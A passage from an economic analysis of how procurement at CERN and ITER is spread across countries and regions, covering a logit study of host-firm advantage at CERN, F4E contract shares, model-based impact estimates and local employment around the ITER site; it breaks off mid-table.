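The WIFO data cover only firms that won orders, so they can't show whether French and Swiss firms win more because they succeed more often or because more of them try. In a 2021 article in *Industrial and Corporate Change*, University of Milan economists Bastianin and Del Bo tried to separate the two explanations by studying firms that had registered with CERN to supply the LHC.

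CERN gave at least one LHC order to 285 (53%) of the 541 firms identified as having registered between 1997 and 2007. French and Swiss firms made up 47% of the firms that won orders but only 16% of those that did not.

This difference could have other causes, such as the firms' size or industry. Bastianin and Del Bo therefore used a logit model, which estimates how several factors together affect the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. Each firm gets a score *m*, which the model converts into a probability *p* of winning at least one order:

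*p* = e^*m* / (1 + e^*m*)

The score depends on the firm's size, industry and year of registration, how long it has been in CERN's database and how many orders it has registered for. It also depends on its country's return coefficient and on whether CERN's experts judge that it offers high-tech products. French and Swiss firms get an additional amount, which the model estimates from the data.

Bastianin and Del Bo estimated that being French or Swiss adds 1.58 to a firm's *m*. A typical low-tech firm from another country has an *m* of about −0.52, which gives it a 37% probability of winning an order. A similar French or Swiss firm has an *m* of 1.06 and a 74% probability. For high-tech firms, the probability is 49% elsewhere and 82% in the host states. The host advantage is therefore 37 percentage points for low-tech firms and 33 for high-tech firms. Offering high-tech products raises a firm's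 probability by only 8 to 12 points.

The estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.4, so the low-tech French or Swiss firm's probability could be anywhere from 55% to 87%. Even at the low end, the firm has an advantage of 18 points.

The result also passed several checks. The additional amount stayed between 1.5 and 1.6 when Bastianin and Del Bo dropped firms that registered in 2007, or in either 2006 or 2007, when few LHC orders remained. A probit model, which uses a different curve to turn scores into probabilities, also showed a clear advantage. When they used the return coefficient for supplies alone, instead of the average for supplies and services, the amount fell to 1.24 but remained statistically significant.

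When they estimated the two hosts separately, the advantage was significant for France (1.35) but not for Switzerland (0.55). They concluded that the advantage comes mainly from French firms. However, the margin of error for Switzerland is so wide that the true Swiss advantage could be larger than the French one. Switzerland also has an exceptionally high return coefficient, which is already part of the score, so its effect is hard to separate from that of being Swiss.

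The advantage was significant among low-tech firms (1.80) but not among high-tech firms (1.18). The tests covered only 264 low-tech and 215 high-tech firms, so this gap too could easily be due to chance.

A more serious problem is the large number of British firms that failed. They made up 36% of the unsuccessful firms and 7% of the successful ones. Multiplying such percentages by the number of firms gives approximate success rates for each country:

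| Country | Firms that registered | Firms that won an order | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 78 | 61 | 78% |
| France | 96 | 73 | 75% |
| Germany | 81 | 52 | 63% |
| Italy | 48 | 30 | 63% |
| United Kingdom | 112 | 19 | 17% |
| Other countries | 126 | 51 | 40% |

Host firms succeeded about 77% of the time and all other firms 41%, a gap of 35 points. Without the British firms, the other firms' rate rises to 52% and the gap shrinks to about 25 points. The gap with German and Italian firms alone is only about 14 points. Unlike the model's estimate, these rates are not adjusted for the firms' characteristics, but they suggest that the estimated advantage depends heavily on Britain's poor results. None of Bastianin and Del Bo's checks leaves out the British firms.

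The study also counts a firm that sold CERN a few thousand francs' worth of cable the same as one that built magnets for 50 million, so its results cannot explain the hosts' share of the money. Some local firms may have registered only because CERN's staff had already approached them about a small order. Their high success rate would then reflect how they came to register rather than an advantage over competitors.

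### Nearness

The most obvious explanation is that host firms are close to the site, and this fits much of the product breakdown. French and Swiss firms supply all of CERN's electricity, 93% of its security services and 81% of its repair and installation work, but only 28% of its electrical equipment. Streicher and Gabelberger attribute the hosts' share to goods and services that CERN can best buy locally. Their journal version, *The Global Value Chains of CERN Procurement* (2026), also refers to "structural reasons".

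Being close to CERN can also help a firm that sells goods. Its engineers can visit CERN to discuss a drawing, and CERN's engineers can inspect the work without flying. Bastianin and Del Bo mention lower monitoring costs and a shared language as possible reasons for the host advantage.

The cost of travel may put off distant firms even when they are interested. At CERN's 2023 forum for construction firms, people from France and Switzerland made up 56 of the 80 participants on site but 9 of the 49 who joined online, according to CERN (2024). Portugal had 2 people on site and 11 online.

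### Information and experience

Distant firms may also never hear about a contract. Under the rules Bastianin and Del Bo describe, CERN staff placed orders below 10,000 francs directly with a firm of their choice. For orders between 10,000 and 200,000 francs, CERN asked selected firms for prices without a public announcement. Above 50,000 francs, it also informed the members' industrial liaison officers, who could suggest other firms. Only orders above 200,000 francs required a public announcement.

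Rosemberg and colleagues report that orders below 10,000 francs made up about 10% of the value of all orders, and orders below 200,000 francs about 40%. Even if French and Swiss firms had won every order below 200,000 francs, they would still have needed about a quarter of the value of larger orders to reach their overall share of 54%. That is more than the 18% of contributions their countries paid, so a lack of public announcements cannot be the whole explanation.

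Public announcements may not reach everyone either. Crescenzi, Piazza and Gutleber (2024), in *Harnessing Big Science*, point out that many small firms do not know they could work with CERN, and that CERN and the liaison officers do not always know what firms in a region can offer. Small firms may also be unable to supply everything in a large contract. Crescenzi and colleagues recommend splitting up such contracts and advertising tenders on TED, the European Union's online procurement journal. If the hosts' share fell after CERN began advertising there, that would be good evidence that information matters.

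In 2024 CERN raised the threshold for a full market survey and tender from 200,000 to 400,000 francs. CERN reports that 65 purchases in 2025 avoided the full procedure as a result, typically taking three months instead of nine. Orders between the old and new thresholds made up another 10% of the value from 1999 to 2024. If CERN now announces fewer orders of this size, the firms it already knows may benefit, although CERN expects the simpler procedure to attract more bidders.

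Experience with CERN could help firms keep an early advantage. In Bastianin and Del Bo's model, firms were more likely to win an order if they had been in the database longer or had registered for more orders. Winning may also make a firm more competitive. Rosemberg and colleagues compared 815 firms that received their first CERN order between 2016 and 2024 with similar firms that had never supplied CERN. Within five years, the suppliers' turnover grew by an additional 14% and their employment by an additional 13%. In a separate survey, about 72% of suppliers said working with CERN had improved their technical expertise.

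The French company B&S International has provided electromechanical services on CERN's site since 1978. It may have benefited at first from being nearby, but after more than forty years it also knows the equipment and the people, which a new bidder would find hard to match, even one based nearby. But experience cannot explain all of the host advantage that Bastianin and Del Bo found, because their model already adjusts for time in the database and number of registrations.

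### Price

French and Swiss firms may make better offers. They have lower transport and travel costs, which matter most for heavy goods and work that requires frequent visits. But Swiss wages are high, so a price advantage seems less likely for labour-intensive work that a foreign firm could do at home.

CERN's alignment rule lets firms from poorly balanced countries match the lowest bid. When a Swiss firm wins a supply contract under this rule, it has either offered a price that its rivals would not match or faced little competition. Neither the WIFO data nor Bastianin and Del Bo's data include losing bids, so they cannot show which is more common.

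### Favouritism

CERN's staff might also prefer firms from the host states. Bastianin and Del Bo cite research showing that governments often favour domestic firms, but CERN is not a national government, and its formal rules favour countries with low returns. They also suggest that contracts might compensate the hosts for the local nuisance a large laboratory causes, though they offer no evidence that CERN uses contracts this way.

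Under the formal rules, staff could still favour local firms informally, by inviting familiar ones to bid or by writing a specification with a particular firm's product in mind. Bastianin and Del Bo also found no statistically significant benefit for firms from poorly balanced countries, even though the rules should have helped them. This may be because the rules applied only to larger contracts, while the study counted orders of any size.

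The product breakdown gives some evidence against a general preference for host firms. Swiss firms won little of the electrical equipment, and Spanish firms won more building construction than French or Swiss firms did. But governments watch the largest contracts most closely, so favouritism could be more common in smaller orders, and the breakdown does not separate orders by size.

Bastianin and Del Bo's model shows that size, industry and technology do not account for the host advantage. It cannot separate nearness from favouritism, because it records only whether a firm is French or Swiss. A firm in Brittany therefore counts as local and one in Turin does not, though Turin is much closer to Geneva. Comparing such firms would help to tell the two explanations apart, since the Turin firm should do better if nearness matters, and the Breton firm if CERN favours the host states. CERN's lists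 of invited firms and their bids would also help, because they would show whether host firms win because CERN invites more of them, because they charge less, or because CERN chooses them over cheaper rivals.

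## Where Europe's ITER money went, 2018 to 2024

Fusion for Energy (F4E), the agency that buys Europe's contribution to ITER, has no rules like CERN's to help firms from countries with low returns, and most of its money goes to France. The best evidence is *Fusion for Energy Impact on Europe's Economy and Industrial Competitiveness (2018-2024)*, which F4E commissioned and announced in March 2026. CSIL, a research institute in Milan, worked on it with the consultancies Trinomics and Cambridge Econometrics.

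### Contract payments by country

F4E paid its contractors 3.12 billion euros between 2018 and 2024, in 2024 prices. France received about 60% of this, Italy 20%, Spain 13% and all other countries 7%.

Buildings, infrastructure and power supplies took 53% of the money. The magnets and the blanket, the layer of panels lining the inside of the reactor, took 9% each, and the vacuum vessel took 7%. The other ITER parties' agencies spend almost everything on fusion technology, because only Europe has to construct the buildings.

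The national shares are approximate. About a tenth of the 2,440 contracts active in these years involved firms from more than one country. For example, three Italian firms lead the contract for Europe's sections of the vacuum vessel, with subcontractors in nine other countries, including France and Korea. Fusion for Energy lists a consortium under its leader's country. In its *Annual list of Contracts 2025*, a contract that the French firm Alsymex shares with Idom of Spain appears only under Spain. If CSIL's payment data follow the same practice, some of the money recorded for Italy and Spain went to firms in other countries.

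The 2025 list also gives limited evidence on whether F4E's staff favour French firms. Favouritism should be most visible in contracts that staff negotiate with a supplier without publishing a notice first. The list has ten such contracts, worth 21.3 million euros in total. German suppliers won 86% of the value, Spanish suppliers 13% and French suppliers 2%. One order from a German supplier, for remote-controlled manipulator arms, was worth 18 million euros, so the shares could easily differ in another year.

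### The other countries' shares without France

ITER's location explains why French firms do so much of the building work, but not how the other countries divide the rest. CSIL puts Italy's share of contracts at 20.4%, Spain's at 12.8%, Germany's at 3.5% and the remaining EU countries' at 2.1%. These add up to 38.8%, so Italy's share excluding France is 53% (20.4 / 38.8).

The last column treats each country's share of EU industrial value added in the same way.

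| Country | Share of contracts | Share without France | Share of EU industry without France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 20.4% | 53% | 14% |
| Spain | 12.8% | 33% | 7% |
| Germany | 3.5% | 9% | 36% |
| Other EU countries | 2.1% | 5% | 42% |

Italy and Spain have about a fifth of EU industry outside France but won 86% of the contracts that did not go to France. Germany's share of these contracts is a quarter of its share of industry. Neither Italy nor Spain hosts the reactor, so hosting cannot explain this part of the imbalance.

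The 2.1% for the other EU countries is probably too low. CSIL also reports that the Netherlands, Belgium and Portugal each received between 1% and 3%, which would add up to at least 3%. Correcting this would change the shares by only a few percentage points.

### How much of the other spending rests on assumption

F4E-related spending also included about 2.5 billion euros outside F4E's supply contracts. Most of it was cash for the ITER Organization. CSIL assigns 58% of the 2.5 billion to France, 22% to Spain and 10% to Italy.

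The French figure depends mainly on CSIL's assumption that 80% of the European cash spent by the ITER Organization stayed in France. CSIL did not trace where the money went. It also assumed that France received 20% of F4E's administrative spending and that Spain, where F4E has its headquarters, received the other 80%. The total in the table is lower than 2.5 billion because it adds up CSIL's yearly amounts, which are in the prices of each year.

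| Category | Million euros, 2018–2024 | How CSIL divided it | France's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash for the ITER Organization | 1,429 | 80% to France | 1,143 |
| F4E administration | 464 | 20% to France | 93 |
| Other F4E spending | 238 | Like F4E's contracts outside buildings | about 90 |
| Cash for Japan | 101 | All to Japan | 0 |
| European Commission administration | 49 | All to Belgium | 0 |
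| Total | 2,281 | | about 1,320 |

The two fixed percentages account for 54 percentage points of France's 58% share, and data on contracts account for only 4. If the ITER Organization had spent 50% of the cash in France instead of 80%, France's share of this spending would fall from 58% to 39%. Its share of everything F4E spent, contracts included, would fall from 59% to 51%.

An 80% share is plausible, because much of the cash pays people who work at the site. ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* (2025) shows cash contributions of 386 million euros that year and staff costs of 190 million. But CSIL's model treats the French part of the cash as orders from French firms, with the same mix of industries as F4E's French contracts for work other than buildings, so it probably overstates orders to French manufacturers and understates what ITER's staff spent in shops and on housing.

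CSIL divided the smaller category of "other F4E spending" among countries in the same proportions as the non-building contracts. France's share works out at 30% to 40%, so French firms won roughly a third of the contracts for magnets, vessels and other technology. To reach 60% of all contract payments, they must have received around four-fifths of the money for buildings, infrastructure and power supplies.

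### Contracts from the ITER Organization and the other six parties

CSIL's study covers only European money, but the other six parties also send cash to the ITER Organization. Europe had supplied 2.462 billion euros by the end of 2024, or 44% of the parties' cash, according to Fusion for Energy (2025). This implies that the other six had paid about 3.1 billion euros. If 80% of that also stayed in France, the country received about 2.5 billion euros from outside Europe that CSIL's figures omit.

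The ITER Organization committed 901 million euros in 2024. Without a breakdown by country, we cannot check CSIL's 80% figure or say how much French firms won.

The six parties have also supplied more than 60% of the in-kind contributions so far. French manufacturers may have won some of the orders or subcontracts for these contributions, but there are no figures.

F4E and the ITER Organization are integrating their teams, and CSIL notes that F4E may hand over the management of some contracts. The ITER Organization would then open them to firms worldwide, not just in Europe, which could reduce the French, Italian and Spanish shares.

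### France's return ratio

France pays for ITER both as host and through the EU budget, so its return ratio has to include both payments. CSIL's simplified split assigns 80% of the cost to the EU budget, 19% to France as host and 1% to F4E's members in equal parts.

CSIL does not state France's share of the EU money. If it was a sixth, France's total share of the cost was:

19% + (80% × 1/6) = 32.3%

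France received 60% of the contract payments, so its return ratio was 60 / 32.3, or about 1.9. The ratio does not depend much on the assumption that France supplied a sixth of the EU money. It would be 1.9 if France supplied 15% and 1.7 if it supplied 20%.

Judging by recent budgets, France seems to have paid slightly less than CSIL assumes. Its host contribution is nominally 20% of Europe's part, but according to Fusion for Energy, the calculation leaves out administration, transport, joint projects with Japan and some other items. France and the European Commission agreed on this method in 2022 and backdated it to 2021. According to budgets on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, France's host payments were 117 million euros in 2023, 60 million in 2024 and 134 million in 2025, while the EU paid 462, 556 and 635 million. France's direct share over the three years was just under 16%, which would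 raise its return ratio to about 2.0.

France's ratio at ITER is therefore close to its long-term ratio of 2.0 at CERN, and much lower than Switzerland's ratio of 7.0 at CERN. French firms win a far larger share of the contracts at ITER than at CERN, but France also pays a far larger share of the cost.

A third of F4E's total spending is about €1.8 billion, and French contractors received about €1.9 billion. Contracts alone therefore returned to France roughly what it paid, before counting the money that the ITER Organization spent there.

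Outside buildings, French firms' share of contracts is roughly a third, about the same as France's share of the cost, so the ratio of the two is close to 1. France's advantage in F4E contracts comes almost entirely from construction and related work at the site. Germany received 3.5% of the contracts. Its ratio would be 1 if it supplied 4.4% of the EU money, but it supplies several times that, so its ratio is well below 1.

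### What would have happened without the spending

CSIL and its partners used E3ME, a model of the world economy, to estimate how much value added and employment each country gained from F4E's payments. They matched the payments to countries and industries, removed this demand from the model and compared the result with what happened. The difference includes gains at the contractors' suppliers and gains from spending by people who earned money from the work.

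In E3ME, demand largely determines how much firms produce, and some workers and factories can be idle, so extra public spending can raise total output. In many other economic models, prices adjust until all capacity is in use, so the same spending would mostly draw workers away from other jobs. Using E3ME therefore makes a larger estimated effect more likely.

The size of the gain also depends on what would otherwise have happened to the money. CSIL compared F4E's actual spending with three alternatives:

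- Governments save the money, and nobody spends it.
- Governments cut taxes by the same amount. Each country's tax cut depends on how much it paid towards F4E.
- Governments invest the money elsewhere. CSIL gives 19% to France and divides most of the rest among countries in the same way as ordinary EU spending.

The table shows the difference F4E's spending made over the seven years. A job-year is one job lasting one year. "All countries" means the EU and Switzerland.

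| | Value added if money saved (bn euros) | If taxes cut | If invested elsewhere | Job-years if money saved | If taxes cut | If invested elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 5.95 | 3.95 | 0.37 | 39,000 | 16,800 | 5,500 |
| France | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 23,400 | 18,500 | 16,200 |
| Spain | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6,800 | 3,000 | 3,800 |
| Italy | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4,400 | 2,700 | 2,800 |
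| Germany | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 1,800 | – | −1,400 |
| All except France | 2.2 | 0.4 | −1.8 | 15,600 | −1,700 | −10,700 |

Fusion for Energy's *Europe's economy benefits from F4E activities according to new study* (2026) reports only the first comparison, which gives the largest gains. That comparison is also the least realistic, because governments rarely leave money permanently unused. The other two give a better estimate of what each country gave up by paying for ITER.

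Germany's value added was 354 million euros lower than it would have been with a tax cut instead. Germany pays much more towards F4E through the EU budget than F4E spends on German firms. The shortfall was 92 million euros for the Netherlands, 59 million for Romania and 58 million for Poland. In 23 of the 28 countries, a tax cut would have created more jobs.

Every country except France, Spain, Italy and Portugal would have gained more value added if the money had been invested elsewhere. Poland would have gained 4,600 job-years, Romania 2,800 and the Czech Republic 1,500. Countries that receive a lot of ordinary EU spending do well in this comparison because CSIL divides the money the way the EU divides that spending. France still gains 2.2 billion euros from ITER, even though the alternative would return its host contribution.

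No country loses much. Germany lost 354 million euros, or about 50 million a year, which hardly anyone in an economy of that size would notice. France's gain is ten times as large, and much of it goes to a few industries, so French firms have more reason to defend the spending than German firms have to oppose it.

However, France's gain of 3.6 billion euros over a tax cut may be too high. The gain in the first comparison was less than 0.2 billion higher, which implies that a tax cut would have added less than 0.2 billion to the French economy, compared with 0.7 billion in Germany. But France pays about a third of F4E's costs, so its tax cut should have been one of the largest. The employment figures are easier to believe because they imply that a tax cut would have created 4,900 job-years in France.

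### What the contractors gained

French contractors did not necessarily make good profits, even though France had a large gain in value added. CSIL surveyed 266 of F4E's suppliers across all countries and received 61 replies. Of the firms that replied, 47% said the work had increased their turnover and 28% said it had made them more profitable, while 16% reported losses. In interviews, many firms complained that F4E's paperwork and slow decisions left them with little profit.

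CSIL also compared suppliers with similar firms that had no F4E contract. Suppliers' employment grew by about 10% more in the two years after they signed, although the evidence is statistically weak. CSIL found no clear effect on turnover. A French contractor may therefore want to protect the jobs and revenue that ITER brings, even if the profits are modest.

The construction industry also gained less from F4E's spending as major buildings were completed. Compared with a scenario in which the money was saved, the spending added 198 million euros to construction in 2018 but only 57 million in 2024.

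### The projection to 2039 and the earlier studies

CSIL expects F4E's spending from 2025 to 2039 to add 9.88 billion euros and 67,400 job-years compared with saving the money. Compared with a tax cut, the expected gain is 3.67 billion euros and 8,500 job-years. But CSIL expects that investing the money elsewhere would add 0.99 billion euros and 12,700 job-years more than ITER.

CSIL attributes the difference to the alternative investment reaching more countries and industries, including some that are more productive or employ more people. It considers the difference small enough to treat the two options as roughly equal. The projection is also uncertain because there were no official spending forecasts beyond 2029, so the researchers drew up their own and revised them with F4E's staff. The model also leaves out new products and businesses that might come from ITER work.

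France, Spain and Italy still gain the most in the projection. If the total effect is about zero or slightly negative, losses in other countries offset their gains.

Two earlier studies also found that ITER spending did little better than other spending for Europe as a whole. In 2018, Trinomics and Cambridge Econometrics completed the first, which covered 2008 to mid-2017. They estimated that F4E's spending had generated almost 4.8 billion euros in value added and 34,000 job-years compared with no spending. Compared with spending the money elsewhere, the gain in value added was only 132 million euros.

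Trinomics' *What are the impacts of the nuclear fusion research megaproject ITER?* describes the value added as almost equal to the spending. This is hard to reconcile with Trinomics' *What are the impacts of EU spending on ITER*, which puts F4E's spending by mid-2017 at just over 2.2 billion euros. That lower figure may cover only part of the spending used in the model.

The consultancies LGI and IHS Markit carried out the second study, which the EU published in 2021. According to CSIL, they estimated a gain of 1.7 billion euros for 2008 to 2019, but only 104 million when compared with other spending. The 1.7 billion figure is much lower than the 2018 estimate even though it covers a longer period, so the studies' methods must differ.

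CSIL also says the second study found 29,500 jobs "annually", but this is probably a total for the whole period. If ITER had supported that many jobs every year, each would have produced less than 5,000 euros of value added a year.

The three studies give different estimates of ITER's total effect, but in all of them its advantage over other spending has been small, at between 0.1 and 0.4 billion euros. Jobs and growth are therefore a weak argument for ITER for Europe as a whole, though they are a strong one for France.

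### Whether F4E should have a return rule

F4E chooses suppliers for value for money and has no *juste retour* rule. CSIL compared this policy with those of CERN and the European Space Agency (ESA), which both consider how much each country gets back in contracts. ESA goes further, aiming to award contracts in line with each country's contribution.

CSIL interviewed three people or teams from these organisations. They gave two main arguments for return rules:

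- They help to keep political support, since a large contributor that feels cheated might cut its funding.
- A country without expertise in a field can build it up by contributing more, because its firms will then receive more work.

They also described several disadvantages:

- Buyers have fewer firms to choose from, which weakens competition.
- Balancing the returns takes up staff time and can conflict with the project's technical goals.
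- Governments start to ask what they will get from each project, and they push for favourites of their own.
- Firms can win work by lobbying their government to contribute more, so they have less reason to improve their prices and products.
- Firms can open an office in a country with low returns just to qualify for its contracts.

The interviewees saw more disadvantages than benefits, and CSIL concluded that F4E's approach is probably the right one for ITER. This evidence is limited because there were few interviews and F4E was the study's client.

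Under CERN's alignment rule, a firm from a poorly balanced country that bids slightly above the lowest price must match that price to win. CSIL also wrongly states that such firms can win with their higher bids, which makes CERN's system look more expensive than it is. The objection about cost is therefore stronger against a strict system like ESA's than against alignment.

A return rule would be harder to design for F4E than for CERN. France is the only EU country that makes large separate payments to F4E, so to set fair shares, F4E would have to calculate how much of each country's EU contribution goes to ITER.

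The rule might also do little to reduce France's share. If French firms kept four-fifths of the building work and won nothing else, they would still have about 42% of all contracts, while France pays 32% of the cost. Outside buildings, France's share of contracts is already roughly in line with what it pays. A rule for those contracts would mainly move work from Italian and Spanish firms to firms in Germany and other countries. F4E would then have to pass over suppliers that had made the best offers for technically difficult components.

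The lack of a rule has caused some friction. Several F4E and policy representatives told CSIL that member states were concerned about the balance of contracts. CSIL warns that such concerns could put funding at risk, but it does not name the countries or report that any of them threatened to withhold money.

### ITER in the EU budget from 2028

If the friction were serious, it should show in the talks on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034. All member states must agree to the budget and the European Parliament must consent (Eunews, 2025). Germany, Poland or any other country unhappy with its share of contracts could therefore hold up the whole budget, or at least use its veto to bargain over ITER.

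The European Commission wants to combine ITER's funding with Euratom's research programme. Its evaluation of the plan covers 2028 to 2032 and includes nuclear fission research as well as ITER. The proposed programme would cost 6.68 billion euros, according to BILL, a website that tracks legislation. That figure is not directly comparable with the 5.61 billion euros that the EU set aside for ITER alone from 2021 to 2027. The proposal reached the European Parliament in May 2026. F4E treats its own figures for 2028 to 2030 as provisional.

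There is no sign so far that complaints about contracts have reduced ITER's funding. In April 2026 the European Parliament's Budgets Committee called for a total EU budget 10% larger than the Commission had proposed (ERA Portal Austria, *EP demands a 10% budget increase for the next MFF*, 2026). The committee wanted to spread the increase evenly across the budget's three main headings.

The EU's auditors do see a risk to the funding, but for a different reason. They warn that F4E has not kept track of the risks from ITER's new schedule, according to Science|Business' *Changes in the scope and milestones for ITER*. The ITER parties have postponed the end of assembly from 2025 to 2035 and the end of the whole project from 2042 to 2059.

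The EU has already taken 1,052 million euros, or 19%, out of F4E's 2021–2027 allocation by reducing the budgets for 2023, 2024 and 2025. Delays seem a more likely cause than friction, at least for the 2025 cut. In Fusion for Energy's *Decision of the Governing Board Adopting Budget 2025* (2025), the agency made up almost all of a 200 million euro cut with money it had not used in earlier years.

Governments negotiate much of the budget in private, so some may have raised the issue there. Clear evidence would be a government making its support for ITER's funding conditional on more contracts for its firms, or the Commission proposing a return rule at F4E in exchange for such support.

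## What reaches Provence and the Geneva area

National figures do not show how much of the money stays near the two sites. A French contractor at ITER may be based in Marseille or Paris, and a Swiss supplier to CERN in Zurich. Public bodies in Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur, the region around ITER, have counted the contracts that regional firms won. CERN breaks down its return figures only by country, so any estimate for the Geneva area has to be indirect.

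### Contracts won by firms in Provence

The latest regional count comes from Welcome Around ITER, a network of public bodies and chambers of commerce that helps ITER's contractors set up in the region. In a brochure from around 2021, the network put contracts in the region since 2007 at 2.3 billion euros, out of 5.7 billion worldwide. French industrial groups had won more than 3.2 billion.

One of two earlier counts is in a statement by Hugues Parant, the regional prefect, who represents the French state there. ITER published it around 2010. The other is in *First Results From the ITER Project* (2012), by Provence Promotion, the development agency for the Aix-Marseille area.

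| Date of count | All contracts (million euros) | French firms | Firms in the region | Region's share of the French total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2010 | – | over 600 | about 420 | nearly 70% |
| April 2012 | 1,780 | 828 | 490 | 59% |
| Around 2021 | 5,700 | over 3,200 | 2,300 | about 72% |

Regional firms' share of all ITER contracts rose from 28% in 2012 to 40% around 2021. Between those dates they won about 1.8 billion of the 3.9 billion euros in new contracts, or 46%. The increase fits the timing of the main building work, which began in 2010.

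More recent totals have no regional breakdown. *ITER une énergie pour notre avenir* (ITER Organization, 2023) reports that contracts had reached 9 billion euros, with more than half going to French firms. By April 2025 the total was almost 10 billion, according to Gomet', a news site that covers Aix and Marseille. If the region had kept its 40% share, its firms would have won around 4 billion euros by then.

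Métropole Aix-Marseille-Provence, the joint authority for the Marseille and Aix area, gave a much higher French share in its decision *Attribution d'une subvention à l'association Commissariat à l'Energie Atomique* (2025), stating that French firms had won 78% of ITER contracts. This cannot be their share by value if the other totals are comparable, because even winning every contract since the 2021 count would have raised it only to about 75%. The authority may have counted the number of contracts instead of their value, or included only some of them.

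### Which firms count as local

None of these counts includes a definition of a regional firm. The 2.3 billion euros covers contracts "awarded in the Sud Region", another name for Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur. It could include contracts won by a Paris builder's Marseille subsidiary or by a foreign firm's new office. The 3.2 billion covers French groups, so a foreign firm's local office might be counted in the 2.3 billion but not in the 3.2 billion. In that case, the region's true share of the French total would be lower than 72%.

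The Italian engineering company Ansaldo Nucleare, for example, has worked on ITER since 2010 and opened an office in Saint-Paul-lez-Durance, beside the site, in 2019. According to Provence Promotion's *ITER provides Ansaldo Nucleare the opportunity to develop its operations in France* (2023), the office had 30 staff and oversaw four ITER contracts. The company's Italian and English teams had more than 400 people working on nuclear power. Provence Promotion helped the company settle in and recruit, and gave it an "Invest in Provence" award.

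FIRSTonline, an Italian news site, counted the same company's work as an Italian success. Ansaldo Nucleare led an all-Italian consortium that won an ITER assembly contract, which took Italy's total past 1.2 billion euros. The contract is Italian if classified by the lead company's home country, but could be local if classified by the office that runs the work.

Neither answer shows where the money ends up. Because assembly takes place at the site, much of the wage bill goes to people who live in Provence, at least for a time. But the profits may go to Italy, and the tools and materials can come from anywhere. Firms that have always been in the region also send money out of it, since they buy from suppliers elsewhere.

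Consortia make the regional counts less clear, as they do Fusion for Energy's national counts. Five companies share another assembly contract, which they extended in February 2024 to run until 2027. According to Gomet', they include EDF's subsidiary Framatome and a Chinese nuclear engineering firm.

Other foreign contractors besides Ansaldo Nucleare have staff nearby. The Italian company Leonardo has a team in Aix-en-Provence that works on ITER's control systems, according to Provence Promotion's *Leonardo joue un rôle clé dans le projet de fusion nucléaire ITER*. The engineering group Amentum has more than 50,000 employees worldwide and about 200 in France, where two of its five offices are in Aix and Saint-Paul-lez-Durance.

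### Jobs at the site and in the towns around it

According to Belpomo (2026), in *Enjeux ITER*, about 1,250 people worked for the ITER Organization in July 2026 and another 2,500 to 3,000 for some 550 contractors on the site. Visiting specialists, temporary staff and the European agency's team bring the total to between 4,100 and 4,600. The site had issued 5,794 access badges, so some badge holders evidently do not work there every day.

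Many of these jobs are short-term. The ITER Organization estimated in 2023 that 15,000 people had worked on the site at some point since 2007, but contractors had nearly 3,000 workers there at the time. The cumulative total would therefore greatly overstate the number of permanent jobs.

Data on employment in the surrounding towns come from INSEE, France's national statistics institute. *Territoire à 30 minutes autour d'Iter* (Adaoust and Belle, 2017) covers the 36 communes within half an hour's drive of the site. It compares their growth in private-sector employees with growth in five other French areas of similar size that also had many research and design jobs.

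| Annual growth in private-sector employees | 2004–2008 | 2008–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Communes around ITER | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Comparison areas | 2.0% | −0.1% |

Employment in the area around ITER was already growing faster before construction, by 0.7 percentage points a year. After 2008 the gap widened to 2.1 points. If ITER caused the whole increase of 1.4 points, it added about 1,700 jobs in six years (20,700 × 1.4% × 6).

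This estimate is probably too high. One of the comparison areas, Montbéliard, depends heavily on Peugeot's car factories and lost jobs throughout the decade. Without it, the comparison areas grew by 1.8% a year from 2004 to 2014, close to the 2.3% around ITER. Perfume and toiletries, whose main local producer is L'Occitane in Manosque, also added about 400 jobs near ITER that had nothing to do with fusion.

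The strongest sign of an ITER effect is in business services, which include engineering and technical advice as well as cleaning and security. They added 1,300 jobs around the site between 2008 and 2014, growing by 6.5% a year, compared with 0.5% in the other areas.

Building firms in the area, however, lost 500 jobs in the same six years, a steeper fall than in the comparison areas, even though work on ITER's buildings had started. One likely reason is that INSEE counts employees at the establishment that employs them, so a builder employed in Marseille or Lyon who works at ITER is not counted locally. The data also exclude agency workers and end in January 2014, before most of the construction.

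Firms that moved into the area brought 900 jobs between 2004 and 2014, but three-quarters of those jobs came from elsewhere in the Aix-Marseille metropolis. Those jobs helped the towns near the site at the expense of other towns, without adding employment to the region. Nearly a third of the jobs created after 2008 were in establishments with a head office outside the region.

### Where the workers live

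Most people who work at the site commute from other towns. Saint-Paul-lez-Durance had 6,700 jobs in 2013, including about 2,500 at the neighbouring Cadarache research centre, but fewer than 1,300 inhabitants. *Territoire à 30 minutes autour d'Iter*, a companion study for INSEE (Lassagne and Loose, 2017), found that commuting to Saint-Paul-lez-Durance from the two largest towns nearby, Manosque and Pertuis, grew especially fast between 2008 and 2013.

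The number of people commuting into the wider area rose by 18% in those five years. By 2013 they held 12,200 of its 46,700 jobs, or about a quarter, and presumably did much of their shopping where they lived. Even more people commuted out of the area. Half of the workers who moved there kept jobs outside it, and many had come from Aix or Marseille because they wanted a house of their own. Population growth around the site is therefore a poor measure of ITER's effect.

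Before construction, officials worried that ITER would push up the price of land and housing. They expected site workers to need 2,000 homes at the peak, and the families of ITER staff to need another 1,000 between 2010 and 2015. This looked modest, since 18 nearby communes had added 700 homes in 2003 alone and had 2,500 standing empty. But land was already scarce, and the officials feared that speculators would buy it in anticipation. One of their remedies was to give a public land agency the right to step in when an owner tried to sell at an abnormally high price.

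The INSEE studies show that poorer households had few alternatives to the private market, since social housing made up only 7% of main homes in 2013, half the regional share. The number of social homes grew by 14% between 2012 and 2014. The studies do not measure ITER's effect on rents or prices.

The regional council paid for a public international school in Manosque for families from abroad. It opened in 2007 with 130 pupils and had 907 in 2023–24, according to ITER. About two-thirds of them came from ITER families. The rest were mostly local children, so the school also benefits families with no connection to the project.

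### The forecasts and the delays

The main forecasts appeared in Débat public ITER's *Les enjeux du projet* (2006), a document for a public debate on the project. They came from two studies, one by the Institut d'économie publique in Marseille and one by an economic advisory body in the Bouches-du-Rhône, the département (county) that includes the ITER site.

| | Forecast in 2006 | What happened |
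|---|---|---|
| Construction | Ten years, starting in 2008 | Research due to begin in 2035 |
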